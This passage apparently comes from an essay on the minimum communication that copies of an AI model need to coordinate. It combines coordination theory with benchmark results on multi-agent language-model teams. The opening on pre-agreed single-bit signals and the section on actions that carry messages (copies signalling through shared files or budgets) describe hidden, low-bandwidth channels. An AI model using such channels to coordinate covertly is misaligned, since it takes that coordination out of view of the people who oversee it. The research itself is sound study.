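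A signal needs fewer bits if the copies agree where and when to look for it. If each copy checks one agreed place once a day for a year, the thousand copies make 365,000 observations instead of a billion, and 39 bits are enough. The copies can use a single bit to choose between two actions if they know exactly which bit to read and when. An agreed date needs no protection against accidental matches, although a copy with a faulty clock could still act at the wrong time.

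### Tests with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how often language-model agents reach agreement by exchanging messages. In most of their tests every message arrives, so the agents' failures can't be explained by unreliable delivery, which is what keeps the generals from coordinating. Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games with no malicious agents, in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the numbers they started with. Two thirds of the agents had to vote to stop. The groups failed in 58.4% of the games. The failure rate was 84.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 32.6% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and it rose from 53.4% in groups of four to 66.7% in groups of sixteen.

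With the larger model, groups failed 24.6% of the time when the prompt did not mention malicious agents, and 40.9% when it warned that there might be some, even though there were none. Like the generals, these agents had trouble because they were uncertain about the others.

Agents can fail to agree even when they don't have to decide when to stop. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) dropped the vote and had 15 agents exchange numbers for a fixed number of rounds. The agents all ran a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and they still failed in 10% to 40% of trials when none was malicious. Anand and Pappas then added a filter from the classical theory of distributed computing, which removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw them. With the filter, all ten trials succeeded. It adds nothing to what the agents send, and designers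 can install it before the agents start. The exact rates are uncertain with only ten trials per setting, but the increase in the success rate from 60% to 100% is large.

Stronger models do well in small groups. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1. Each agent could talk only to its neighbours, but there were enough rounds for information to cross the network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed, while Llama 4 Scout failed a third of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 15% of the time in these networks and almost always in networks of 100 agents. The agents would not have needed any messages if they had all known to answer 1. Across the benchmark's tasks, Grötschla and colleagues found that agents sometimes settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, or assumed one without telling their neighbours.

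Agreement is even rarer when agents have conflicting interests. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents running open-source models failed to agree in 92.4% of 2,160 games. Groups of people in similar experiments failed between 5% and 82% of the time, depending on the conditions. But in Shao's replayed discussions, agents agreed more often than people did. The agents almost always spoke up, while about a fifth of the human participants never posted. Whether language models agree too little or too much evidently depends on the task.

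Coordination sometimes requires agents to act differently from one another. In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at the same moment, nobody can eat, and the group is in deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to groups of five agents running the same model. When the agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 reached deadlock in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random reached deadlock in 13%, because they were less likely to all reach for the same side at once.

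Training on the task does not necessarily help. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of episodes, both with and without extra reinforcement learning. Groups could earn a high reward without anyone eating.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst:

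| What the five agents had | Episodes ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| No messages, but a rule about which fork to take first | 0% |

With one round of messages, the agents could announce their intentions but not revise them. With three rounds, they could work out who would do what, although they kept to their stated intentions only 76% of the time. The two zeros each come from 20 episodes, so the true rate in each case could be as high as about 16%. The rule was that even-numbered philosophers should take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. It added one paragraph to each agent's prompt, while three rounds of messages required four to five times as many model calls per episode.

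## What theory says about the communication needed when copies know different things

The fork rule works because it depends only on seat numbers, which the philosophers know before they sit down. Nobody can write such a rule in advance for something that only one copy will find out later, such as which gully holds the glove. Cuff and colleagues work out how much the informed party must send in such cases. In their networks, chance or something else outside the group's control fixes some parties' actions, and the other parties choose actions to fit. They ask what joint patterns of action the parties can produce when each link carries a limited number of bits per action, rather than how to deliver a message accurately.

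Prior agreement is enough when nature fixes nothing, but a party that receives no messages can't respond to an action that nature has fixed.

### Following another copy's news

Suppose nature gives one copy a long series of actions, X. After seeing the whole series, that copy sends one message to a second copy, which then chooses its own series, Y. The copies want certain pairs of actions to occur with certain frequencies. For example, they may want Y to equal X nine times in ten. The message needs at least I(X;Y) bits per action, the mutual information between X and Y, and Cuff and colleagues prove that this is enough.

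So few bits are enough because the copies can prepare a numbered list of randomly generated series for the second copy in advance. When the first copy learns its own series, it searches the list for an entry that fits and sends the entry's number. A random entry covering n actions fits with a probability of roughly 2^(−nI), where I is short for I(X;Y). A list with slightly more than 2^(nI) entries will therefore almost certainly contain one that fits, and its number takes about nI bits to send.

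If X is a series of fair coin tosses, the second copy needs 1 − h(q) bits per toss to match a share q of them. Here h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome that is yes with probability q. Matching every toss takes 1 bit per toss, and matching 90% takes 0.53 bits. With 0.1 bits per toss, the second copy can match 68%. Blind guessing matches 50%, so a tenth of the capacity needed for perfect matching gives more than a third of the possible improvement.

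A copy that follows private news also becomes harder to predict for copies that haven't heard it. Cuff and colleagues show this with a third party, Z, who receives nothing. The second party can match Z perfectly by prior agreement, or follow X closely, but can't do both. For quantities that follow a bell curve, they find that

ρ²(X,Y) / (1 − 2^(−2R)) + ρ²(Y,Z) ≤ 1

where ρ is the correlation between two parties' actions (1 if they move together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated) and R is the number of bits per action that the second party receives. If the second party's correlation with the news is 0.8, its correlation with the uninformed party can be at most 0.6, even with unlimited bits. At one bit per action, the ceiling drops to 0.38. A group that was acting in unison can therefore lose some of its unity when news reaches only some of its members.

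### Dividing tasks

Now suppose that there are k tasks, that nature gives the first copy one of them at random in each round, and that the second copy must take any other task. Before the second copy hears anything, its task could be any of the k, and once it knows the first copy's task, k − 1 remain. The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(X;Y) = log₂ k − log₂(k − 1) = log₂(k/(k − 1))

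This is much less than the log₂ k bits that the second copy would need to take the same task as the first.

| Number of tasks | Bits per round to take a different task | Bits per round to take the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.0145 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 9.97 |

A fraction of a bit makes sense only as an average over many rounds. Suppose there are 100 tasks and 1,000 rounds. A random schedule for the second copy avoids a clash in any one round with probability 0.99, and in all 1,000 rounds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the copies prepare 262,144 random schedules, the chance that every one contains a clash is about 1 in 80,000. The first copy can then identify a schedule without clashes by sending an 18-bit number, an average of 0.018 bits per round, whereas sending its own 1,000 tasks would take about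 6,640 bits.

The first copy can do this only if it knows all 1,000 of its tasks at the start. If it learns them one at a time, the second copy can plan to do task 1 in every round and switch tasks only when the first copy objects, which happens in one round out of 100. That takes h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits per round, counting silence as a message. This is more than five times the theoretical minimum but still very little.

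This is a problem for the claim that adaptation takes a lot of communication. The second copy adapts jointly with the first by changing what it does in response, yet over 1,000 rounds it needs about as many bits as one announcement of a plan and an hour. The number of bits depends on how far the news narrows the second copy's choice. "Not task 37" leaves 99 acceptable tasks, but "the glove is in gully 5" leaves one place to search. Dividing work takes little communication when every copy already has the same list of tasks.

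### Dividing tasks in larger groups

In the earlier example of three people and three tasks, the amount of communication needed depends on who can talk to whom. Suppose the first person, whose task is already assigned, can speak only to the second, who then speaks to the third. The first link needs 1.585 bits per round, enough to name the first person's task in full, because the other two people's tasks together determine it. The second link needs only 0.585 bits per round, because the third person only has to avoid the first person's task, and the second can take whichever task is left.

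If the first person can speak to each of the others separately, the group can do better with default tasks. With the tasks numbered 0, 1 and 2, the second person plans to do task 1 and the third plans to do task 2. If nature assigns one of those tasks to the first person, the first person tells whoever planned to do it to switch to task 0. Each hears "switch" a third of the time, which takes 0.918 bits per link. Cuff and colleagues get this down to 0.891 bits with another scheme, but they don't know whether that is the minimum.

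The gap between these arrangements widens as the group grows. When k parties have to cover k tasks by passing messages down a chain, the total communication grows in proportion to k, because the early links carry information for everyone further along. With separate links and default tasks, it grows only with the logarithm of k. For 1,000 parties, the chain takes about 1,440 bits per round and the separate links take about 11.4, close to the lower bound of 10. On a message board that everyone reads, like the one OpenAI's agents used, a single 10-bit post naming the first party's task would be enough.

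Default tasks work only if the copies already differ. Suppose 1,024 identical copies have a list of 1,024 tasks and each picks one at random. The chance that no copy picks a given task is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 37%. About 377 tasks will therefore go unpicked, while many others will be picked by two or more copies. Whoever starts the copies can prevent this by giving each one a serial number, which takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits per copy. Copy 417 then takes task 417 without exchanging any messages.

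Copies could also draw their own numbers. If each of the 1,024 copies draws 39 random bits, the chance that any two get the same number is about one in a million. But a copy can't tell from its own number whether it ranks fifth or five hundredth, so it doesn't know which task to take. Even with serial numbers, if copy 417 crashes, its task remains undone until someone notices and tells another copy to take it.

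### When the pattern must be unpredictable

Cuff and colleagues use two standards of coordination. Empirical coordination requires only that, over a long run, each combination of actions occurs with the right frequency. The order doesn't matter, so the copies can follow a fixed timetable. Strong coordination requires the sequence of actions to be statistically indistinguishable from random draws. Only strong coordination protects a group against an opponent who studies its habits. Bloch and Kliewer (2013), in *Strong Coordination over a Line Network*, give the example of three agents patrolling a border. An intruder who learnt a fixed timetable could walk through the gaps.

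Common randomness doesn't reduce the communication needed for empirical coordination. If the copies achieve the right frequencies on average over all the values the random bits could take, some value does at least as well as the average. They can choose that value beforehand and write it into the plan.

Common randomness can greatly reduce the communication needed for strong coordination. With 100 tasks and no common randomness, the second copy needs a message of 2 − log₂(100/99), or about 1.99 bits per round, to unpredictably choose a different task from the first copy's. This is 137 times the empirical rate, because the message has to supply shared randomness as well as information about the first copy's task. In effect, the message divides the tasks into two halves, and the second copy picks privately from the half that doesn't contain the first copy's task. If the copies share log₂ 99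 = 6.63 random bits per round, the message shrinks to the empirical rate of 0.0145 bits.

Three copies that are free to choose their tasks can pick different random ones without sending messages, as long as they share some random bits. They use the bits to split the tasks into three equal groups, and each copy draws a task from its own group. Cuff and colleagues show that this takes at most 3 log₂ 3 (about 4.75) shared random bits per round, however many tasks there are.

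Bloch and Kliewer find that the communication links should also follow the dependencies between the agents' actions. Suppose the first agent moves left or right at random, the second matches the first 90% of the time, and the third matches the second 90% of the time. If messages go from first to second to third, and the agents have plenty of common randomness, the formulas give 0.53 bits per move on the first link and 0.32 on the second. If messages go from first to third to second instead, the third agent has to pass on everything the second needs, and each link takes 0.53 bits. Without common randomness, agents in the original order who describe all earlier moves in full need 1 bit on the first link and 1.47 on the second.

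In practice, a random seed may reach some copies and not others. Kurri, Prabhakaran and Sarwate (2019), in *Coordination Through Shared Randomness*, study a coordinator that shares one random string with the first processor and a different one with the second. The coordinator can send both processors a string that marks where their strings differ, so that each can work out the other's. Each bit it sends gives the processors two bits of common randomness. They show that this method is not always the best.

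### Comparing plans and comparing lists

The rates so far apply to long series of similar actions. Communication complexity, a field that began with Andrew Yao's work in 1979, is the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a single question about their combined information. Two questions that sound alike can require very different amounts of communication.

Suppose two copies each hold a plan of a million bits and want to know whether the plans are identical. If they must never be wrong, they must exchange at least a million bits. Imagine that they exchanged the same messages when both held plan P as when both held a different plan, Q. They would then exchange those messages when one held P and the other held Q, since neither would see anything unexpected, and they would wrongly conclude that the plans were identical. Each of the 2^1,000,000 possible plans therefore needs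 its own sequence of messages, and fewer than a million bits can't provide that many.

Copies that accept a tiny chance of error can check whether their plans match using far fewer bits. They use shared random bits to select about half the positions in the plan, and each copy checks whether it has an odd or even number of ones there. Identical plans always give the same answer. Plans that differ give different answers exactly half the time, because including or leaving out a position where they differ changes whether the answers agree. Each test takes one bit of communication, and after 40 tests the chance of missing a difference is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Without shared random bits, one copy can choose a related test and send it along with the result, which takes about 120 bits.

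The copies can also use the test to find where their plans differ. They compare the first halves, then split whichever half contains a difference and repeat. This takes about 20 rounds and 800 bits. But the test only checks whether the plans are identical, so two copies that wrote the same plan in different words would fail it, even though either could carry out the other's version.

Suppose two copies each have a list of items, such as the files they have changed, and want to know whether any item is on both lists. Computer scientists call this the disjointness problem. If there are n possible items and the copies must never be wrong, they need at least n bits, by much the same argument as before. Accepting a small chance of error doesn't help much here. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that, in the worst case, the number of bits is still proportional to the length of the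 lists.

The questions differ because a single difference between two plans makes half of all random tests fail, while a single shared item barely changes any short summary of the lists. The copies have to check each possible item separately, because knowing that they don't share one item reveals nothing about the next. The formal proof shows that each item adds at least a fixed amount to the information the copies must reveal.

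Finding an overlap between two copies' lists is hardest when the lists are long and have at most one item in common. It can then take nearly as much communication as exchanging the lists. Copies that are duplicating much of each other's work can discover this with far less communication. If a tenth of one copy's items are also on the other's list, sending 50 of them at random will turn up a shared one 99.5% of the time. With a million possible items, naming 50 takes about 1,000 bits.

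### When the copies already know some of the same things

Copies that have read the same documents or watched the same events need to send each other less. A sender who knows what the receiver already has can leave it out. David Slepian and Jack Wolf showed in 1973 that the sender can often save just as much without knowing what the receiver has, provided both know how the two sets of information are related statistically.

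Suppose two copies each have a three-bit record, and the records differ in at most one place. The sender can group the eight possible records into four pairs of opposites:

- 000 and 111
- 001 and 110
- 010 and 101
- 011 and 100

The sender sends two bits naming the pair that contains its record. The two records in a pair are opposites, differing in all three places, so only one of them can differ from the receiver's record in at most one place, and that one must be the sender's. The sender can therefore send two bits instead of three without finding out which record the receiver has.

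For long records, the sender needs to send about H(X|Y) bits, the conditional entropy of its record given the receiver's. If each record is a million bits long and the two differ at random in 1% of places, the sender needs about 81,000 bits, even though it doesn't know where the differences are. It divides the possible records into groups, so that records in the same group differ from each other in many places, and sends only the label of the group containing its own record. The receiver then picks the record in that group closest to its own.

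One of Cuff and colleagues' examples shows a similar reduction in communication. Two copies are given different tasks out of three, and a third copy must take the remaining one. The first copy needs to send the second only 1 bit per round instead of 1.585, because the second knows that the first has one of the other two tasks. The second then sends the third 1.585 bits.

If the overlap is smaller than the copies assumed, the receiver may reconstruct the wrong record without realising it. A 40-bit equality check would reveal the error. Estimating how much two copies' knowledge overlaps is harder. A copy that has spent a day on the same bug may need only a small part of a 12,000-bit finding, but nobody has a table of probabilities for what it already knows.

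### Actions that carry messages

Copies that can see one another's actions may not need a separate communication channel. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) gives the example of bridge, where a player who opens with a bid of one club may not want to play in clubs. The player may be using the bid to tell their partner that no suit dominates the hand. But a bid also commits the partnership, so using bids as messages makes the play somewhat worse.

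Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2003), in *Online Matching Pennies*, found the best possible compromise in a simple cooperative game of matching pennies. Alice knows an entire series of fair coin tosses in advance, and Bob knows none of it. In each round, they guess the next toss at the same moment and score a point only if both are right. They then see the toss and each other's guess. They can agree on a strategy before Alice sees the series, but afterwards they can communicate only through their guesses.

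If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns nothing useful and they score in half the rounds on average. Alice can instead use every other guess to show Bob the next toss. They then score in a quarter of the signalling rounds and all of the other rounds, which averages 62.5% of rounds overall.

They can do better by playing in blocks of three tosses. In every round of a block, Bob guesses the side that comes up at least twice in that block. When he is wrong, the round is already lost, so Alice uses her guess to show him the majority for the next block. If he is right in the first two rounds, she uses the third to signal, whether or not he is right again. Three quarters of blocks contain both heads and tails, and they score two points in each of these. In the rest they score 2.5 on average, because Alice's signal is also the correct guess half the time. The average score is 2.125 out of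 3, or about 0.71 per toss.

Cuff and Zhao derive the optimum from a general condition, H(A|X,B) ≥ I(X;B), where X is the toss, A is Alice's guess and B is Bob's. The right side is the information that Bob's guess contains about the toss. Alice has to supply that information in earlier rounds, using whatever freedom remains in her guesses, which is the left side. If the pair scores in a share p of rounds, Alice has most freedom when the other rounds divide equally into those where only she is right, only Bob is right, and both are wrong. The condition then becomes

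h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3 ≥ 1

The highest p that satisfies it is about 0.81. (Cuff and Zhao give the optimum as 0.82, slightly more than their formula yields.) Alice could be right every time, but at the optimum she deliberately makes a mistake in about one round in eight. Bob is right 87% of the time, so roughly 0.45 bits per round reach him through her guesses alone. Cuff and Zhao also show that the optimum stays the same if Bob never sees the tosses. If he could wait for Alice's guess before making his own, he could copy it and they would score every time.

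Gossner, Hernández and Neyman (2006), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, extend the analysis to repeated games in which circumstances change and the better-informed player can share some or all of what it knows, but communicating uses resources. *Coordination in distributed networks via coded actions with application to power control* (2015) describes the same trade-off in engineering, where an agent must choose actions that suit the network's present state and also inform other agents about its future states.

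Control engineers have found cases in which controllers communicate better by acting than by sending messages. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010) compares controllers that signal through the system they jointly control with controllers that use an external channel, where both routes are noisy. With equal weights on the costs, signalling through the system can outperform several external-channel designs by an arbitrarily large factor. In the simulations of *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (2026), a leading controller guides a following one by signalling through the system. This significantly reduced the total cost of control even when the leader could reach the target alone. When it couldn't, signalling let the two reach the target together at a small cost.

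AI copies that edit the same files or draw on the same budget affect what the others see, so information may pass between them even without a message channel.

### Where AI agents depart from the assumptions

Most of these results describe the best possible code for a long series of events. Alice knows every toss in advance, and the copy that divides tasks for 1,000 rounds knows its whole schedule. AI agents usually learn things as they work, and if they collect a long series before sending a message, the others may act too late. Finding the best code can also be impractical. For 10,000 rounds with 100 tasks, the list of schedules would have more than 2¹⁴⁵ entries, too many for any computer to search. Coding the rounds in ten separate blocks of 1,000 is practical and takes only about 180 bits instead of 145.

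The theorems also assume that everyone follows the code exactly, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari's agents kept to their stated intentions only 76% of the time. An agent that writes to the others in ordinary English will use far more characters than an efficient code would, and a reader may still misunderstand. Real teams of language models are therefore likely to need more communication than the minimum rates.

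Other departures from the theory's assumptions reduce the need for messages. Cuff and colleagues assume that nature's action in each round is independent of the last. Real events often follow from earlier ones, and a copy that can predict part of the news needs fewer bits to learn the rest. If several copies see the same public event, they don't have to report it to each other. The minimum still applies to whatever a copy could not have predicted or seen for itself.

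For joint adaptation, the most important assumption is that the parties know all the possible actions and their probabilities before they start. The task-division formula gives the communication needed to choose among k tasks that every copy can already name. A copy that discovers a new kind of task must first describe it to the others, and the formula doesn't include that communication. Ten bits are enough to assign a copy one of 1,024 known bugs, but explaining a bug that the other copies don't know about might take a 2,000-word report.

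## Language-model teams that must combine scattered information

Cuff and colleagues' minimum communication rates apply when a party knows which of its facts the others need. Copies working on a real problem often don't know this, because each has read different documents or run different tests and none has a list of what the others know. A copy may hold the decisive fact and never mention it because it doesn't realize the others lack it.

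Psychologists study this situation with the hidden-profile task, which Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Suppose three people must choose between two candidates for a post. Candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three. All three people know B's three strengths and one of A's, and each also knows a different one of A's other three strengths. Each person knows three strengths for B and only two for A, so they all lean towards B. If they pool their facts, they will see that A has more strengths.

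Stasser and Titus argue that groups often fail to pool their facts because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows and what supports the choice they already favour. *Consilience* (2026) cites Lu, Yuan and McLeod's meta-analysis of 25 years of such studies, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than unshared ones. Groups whose facts were split among members were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list overload as another cause, since people can't remember everything they hear.

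More discussion does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups of three people tried to work out which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. Every member received half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The groups spent more time discussing the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

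### Hidden profiles for copies of one model

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models, which they call HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill. All four know seven facts, for example that the hotels in West City have supplies and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

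- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which villagers can still reach by road.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Each model worked in a team of copies of itself, usually four, and did every task ten times. The agents took turns writing one or two sentences, and nobody told them that their facts differed. After discussion, they chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts from the start.

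Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% accuracy in a team and 98.1% alone. GPT-5 Nano did no better with communication than without it. Newer models may do better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its copies pooled facts.

People found the tasks hard too. Li and colleagues gave three of them to groups of four people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. People who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. On the same three tasks, teams of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, and a single agent with all the facts reached 73.3%. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with all the facts for people, and 31% for the model.

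### A narrow channel or a poor choice of what to send

The HiddenBench agents could have sent each other the missing facts about 18 times. Four agents that each speak in 15 rounds send 60 messages. At 15 words per message, that is 900 words, or about 5,400 bits at 6 bits per word. The four private facts in a typical task take about 50 words, or 300 bits.

To find out where the teams went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. In one version, the software attached all of an agent's facts to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised the discussion after every round. In a third, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence and voted.

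| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a summary after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two structured rounds, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts attached to the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the agents had shared the facts, both models nearly always used them correctly. The structured version is even stronger evidence that a narrow channel was not the problem. It takes only 12 messages, and the agents still didn't know that their facts differed, yet they did far better while sending less because the format made each of them share facts before the group settled on an answer. In ordinary discussions, the weaker models tended to agree on a town before the private facts had come up, while the better ones noticed when a point was new to them and asked for more.

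Longer discussions helped less than changing the agents' instructions. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams scored 10.8% with five rounds, 20.0% with ten, 23.3% with fifteen and 13.3% with twenty, though the margins of error are wide enough that the final drop may be chance. Telling the agents that others might have different information raised the score to 36.7%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, though they evidently still left things out.

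Disagreement helped some models and hurt others. When Li and colleagues told one of the four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the rest, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6% on those tasks.

Larger teams also tended to gain less from talking. The improvement was 34.8 percentage points for teams of three, 25.0 for four, 6.4 for five, 19.7 for six and 0.6 for seven. The trend is rough because each size had different tasks, and the three largest sizes had only five tasks each. Each extra agent also holds another fact the team needs, which makes the task harder even if the agents communicate just as well.

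Sending everything is a good remedy when there are only 300 bits to send. It would be far less practical for 1,000 copies that each had a 2,000-word finding. They would have to choose what to send, and the less they could send, the more their results would depend on choosing well.

### Larger teams with more data

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents, all copies of one model, on 30 tasks that required computing something from data scattered across the team. Each agent received the same amount of data, so the total grew with the team. Depending on the run, the agents could message one another, broadcast to everyone or use shared files.

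The tasks differ in how much information the agents must exchange. To find the largest number in the data, each agent only needs to report the largest number it holds. To compute running totals, each agent mainly needs a figure from its neighbour. To sort the whole list, an agent may need data from any other agent, and every agent had to submit the complete answer.

The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, got 62.0% of answers right on tasks like finding the largest number, 35.1% on tasks like running totals and 11.7% on tasks like sorting. It got none of the sorting-type answers right in teams of 50 or 100. Across all tasks and team sizes, it averaged 36.9%, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next.

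Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. On the sorting tasks, one GPT-OSS-120B agent scored 80% with two agents' worth of data, while a pair scored 41%. With 50 agents' worth, the single agent scored 26.7% and the team scored 0%. The size of the gap between single agents and teams is uncertain, because one table in the paper gives the model's average for pairs across the three types of task as about 62% and another gives it as 34.4%. But the single agent's score clearly fell as the amount of data grew, so some of the difficulty in large teams comes from the amount of data rather than from coordination.

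The agents organised themselves quite sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to agent 0, though nobody had appointed it. The prompt described the structure of the task, but the choice of agent 0 looks like a focal point. On tasks like sorting, having a leader made things worse, because the links between agents could deliver more data than the leader could process.

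Based on the reported message densities, DeepSeek agents sent about 14 messages each in teams of both 20 and 100, although an agent in the larger team has 99 others to hear from. Running out of time does not fully explain this, because agents submitted an answer too early in 37.2% of the 301 runs whose logs Liu and colleagues examined. One agent stopped after contacting 28 of 100 agents. In 29.9% of the runs, agents submitted conflicting answers, and in 28.6% they received all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

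Liu and colleagues conclude that agents can gather information but can't combine it, which is nearly the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The findings differ partly because combining four sentences is much easier than sorting the data of 50 agents. The evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion is also mixed. They point out that many wrong answers were nearly right, but that doesn't prove the agents had received all the data. In the logs, which are more direct evidence, agents stopped too early more often than they miscalculated with complete data, and neither fault comes from a limit on how much the agents could send each other.

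### Does more exchange help?

The hidden-profile results show that team members must share certain facts, but they don't show whether teams do better the more they communicate, or whether communication can do more harm than good. Answering those questions requires experiments that vary how a team communicates while keeping its resources fixed.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, so a team couldn't win just by using more. Except in a side test, all the agents in a team used the same model. In the simplest teams, the workers never communicated, and their answers went into one document unchecked. Other teams had a coordinator that handed out work and checked the results, or had workers that debated with one another.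 A hybrid combined the two.

These are the changes in score compared with a single agent on five of the six sets of tasks:

| Task | Single agent's score | Separate workers | Workers with a coordinator | Workers who debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
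| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, but planning in Minecraft is not. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator can combine the results. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Their messages used up tokens that they needed for reasoning.

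In planning, the workers who never communicated lost the most. The losses seem to come mainly from dividing a task that has to be done in order, and communication reduced them somewhat. Dividing the work accounts for most of the gain in finance, where separate workers achieved 57 of the 81 points. In all five sets of tasks, teams that communicated did better than teams that didn't. This may be because they checked one another's work rather than because they shared facts, since nobody checked the separate workers' answers.

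The sixth set, jobs at a computer's command line, is an exception. Separate workers did 2% better than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19% worse. Kim and colleagues used only 20 of these jobs, and each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that coordination hurt performance.

Communication added many turns. A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns per task, separate workers 11.4, debating teams 26.1, teams with a coordinator 27.7 and hybrids 44.3. Kim and colleagues report this as an overhead of 58% to 515%. They also report that performance levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, but their figures are a poor test of how message volume affects performance, because the total hardly varied. Multiplying messages per turn by turns gives about 11 messages per task for all three kinds of team that communicated. The hybrids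 took more turns to exchange about the same number of messages, and they performed no better.

Very little of what the agents sent was relevant to the answer. In financial analysis, Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination reduced the team's uncertainty about the key quantities by an average of 1.4 bits in successful trials and 0.4 bits in failed ones. An ordinary ten-word sentence takes about 60 bits to encode. The estimate is indirect, but it fits the finding from the hidden-profile tasks that a team's success depends on a small part of what its members write.

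Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable result. If it holds for newer models, those models will gain less from teamwork on tasks of this difficulty, though teamwork may still help on harder ones.

Adding more agents eventually stops helping. In side tests with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on software development tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams.

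### What teams cost in tokens

Except in experiments with fixed budgets, teams usually use far more tokens than single agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent divides a question among several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic gives no such figure for a team made up of copies of one model. Anthropic designed both the system and the test, and it sells its models by the token, so it has an interest in the result.

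According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the team's advantage may come largely from reading more rather than exchanging more information. Most of a team's tokens presumably never pass between agents, because each subagent searches in its own context and sends the lead only a condensed report. Total token use is therefore a poor measure of the bandwidth a team needs.

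In early versions of the system, the lead agent gave subagents too little instruction, and agents distracted one another with too many updates. When the lead's instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits to its task. Better instructions at the start and fewer messages later would both have helped, but a single measure of message volume would not distinguish between these two problems.

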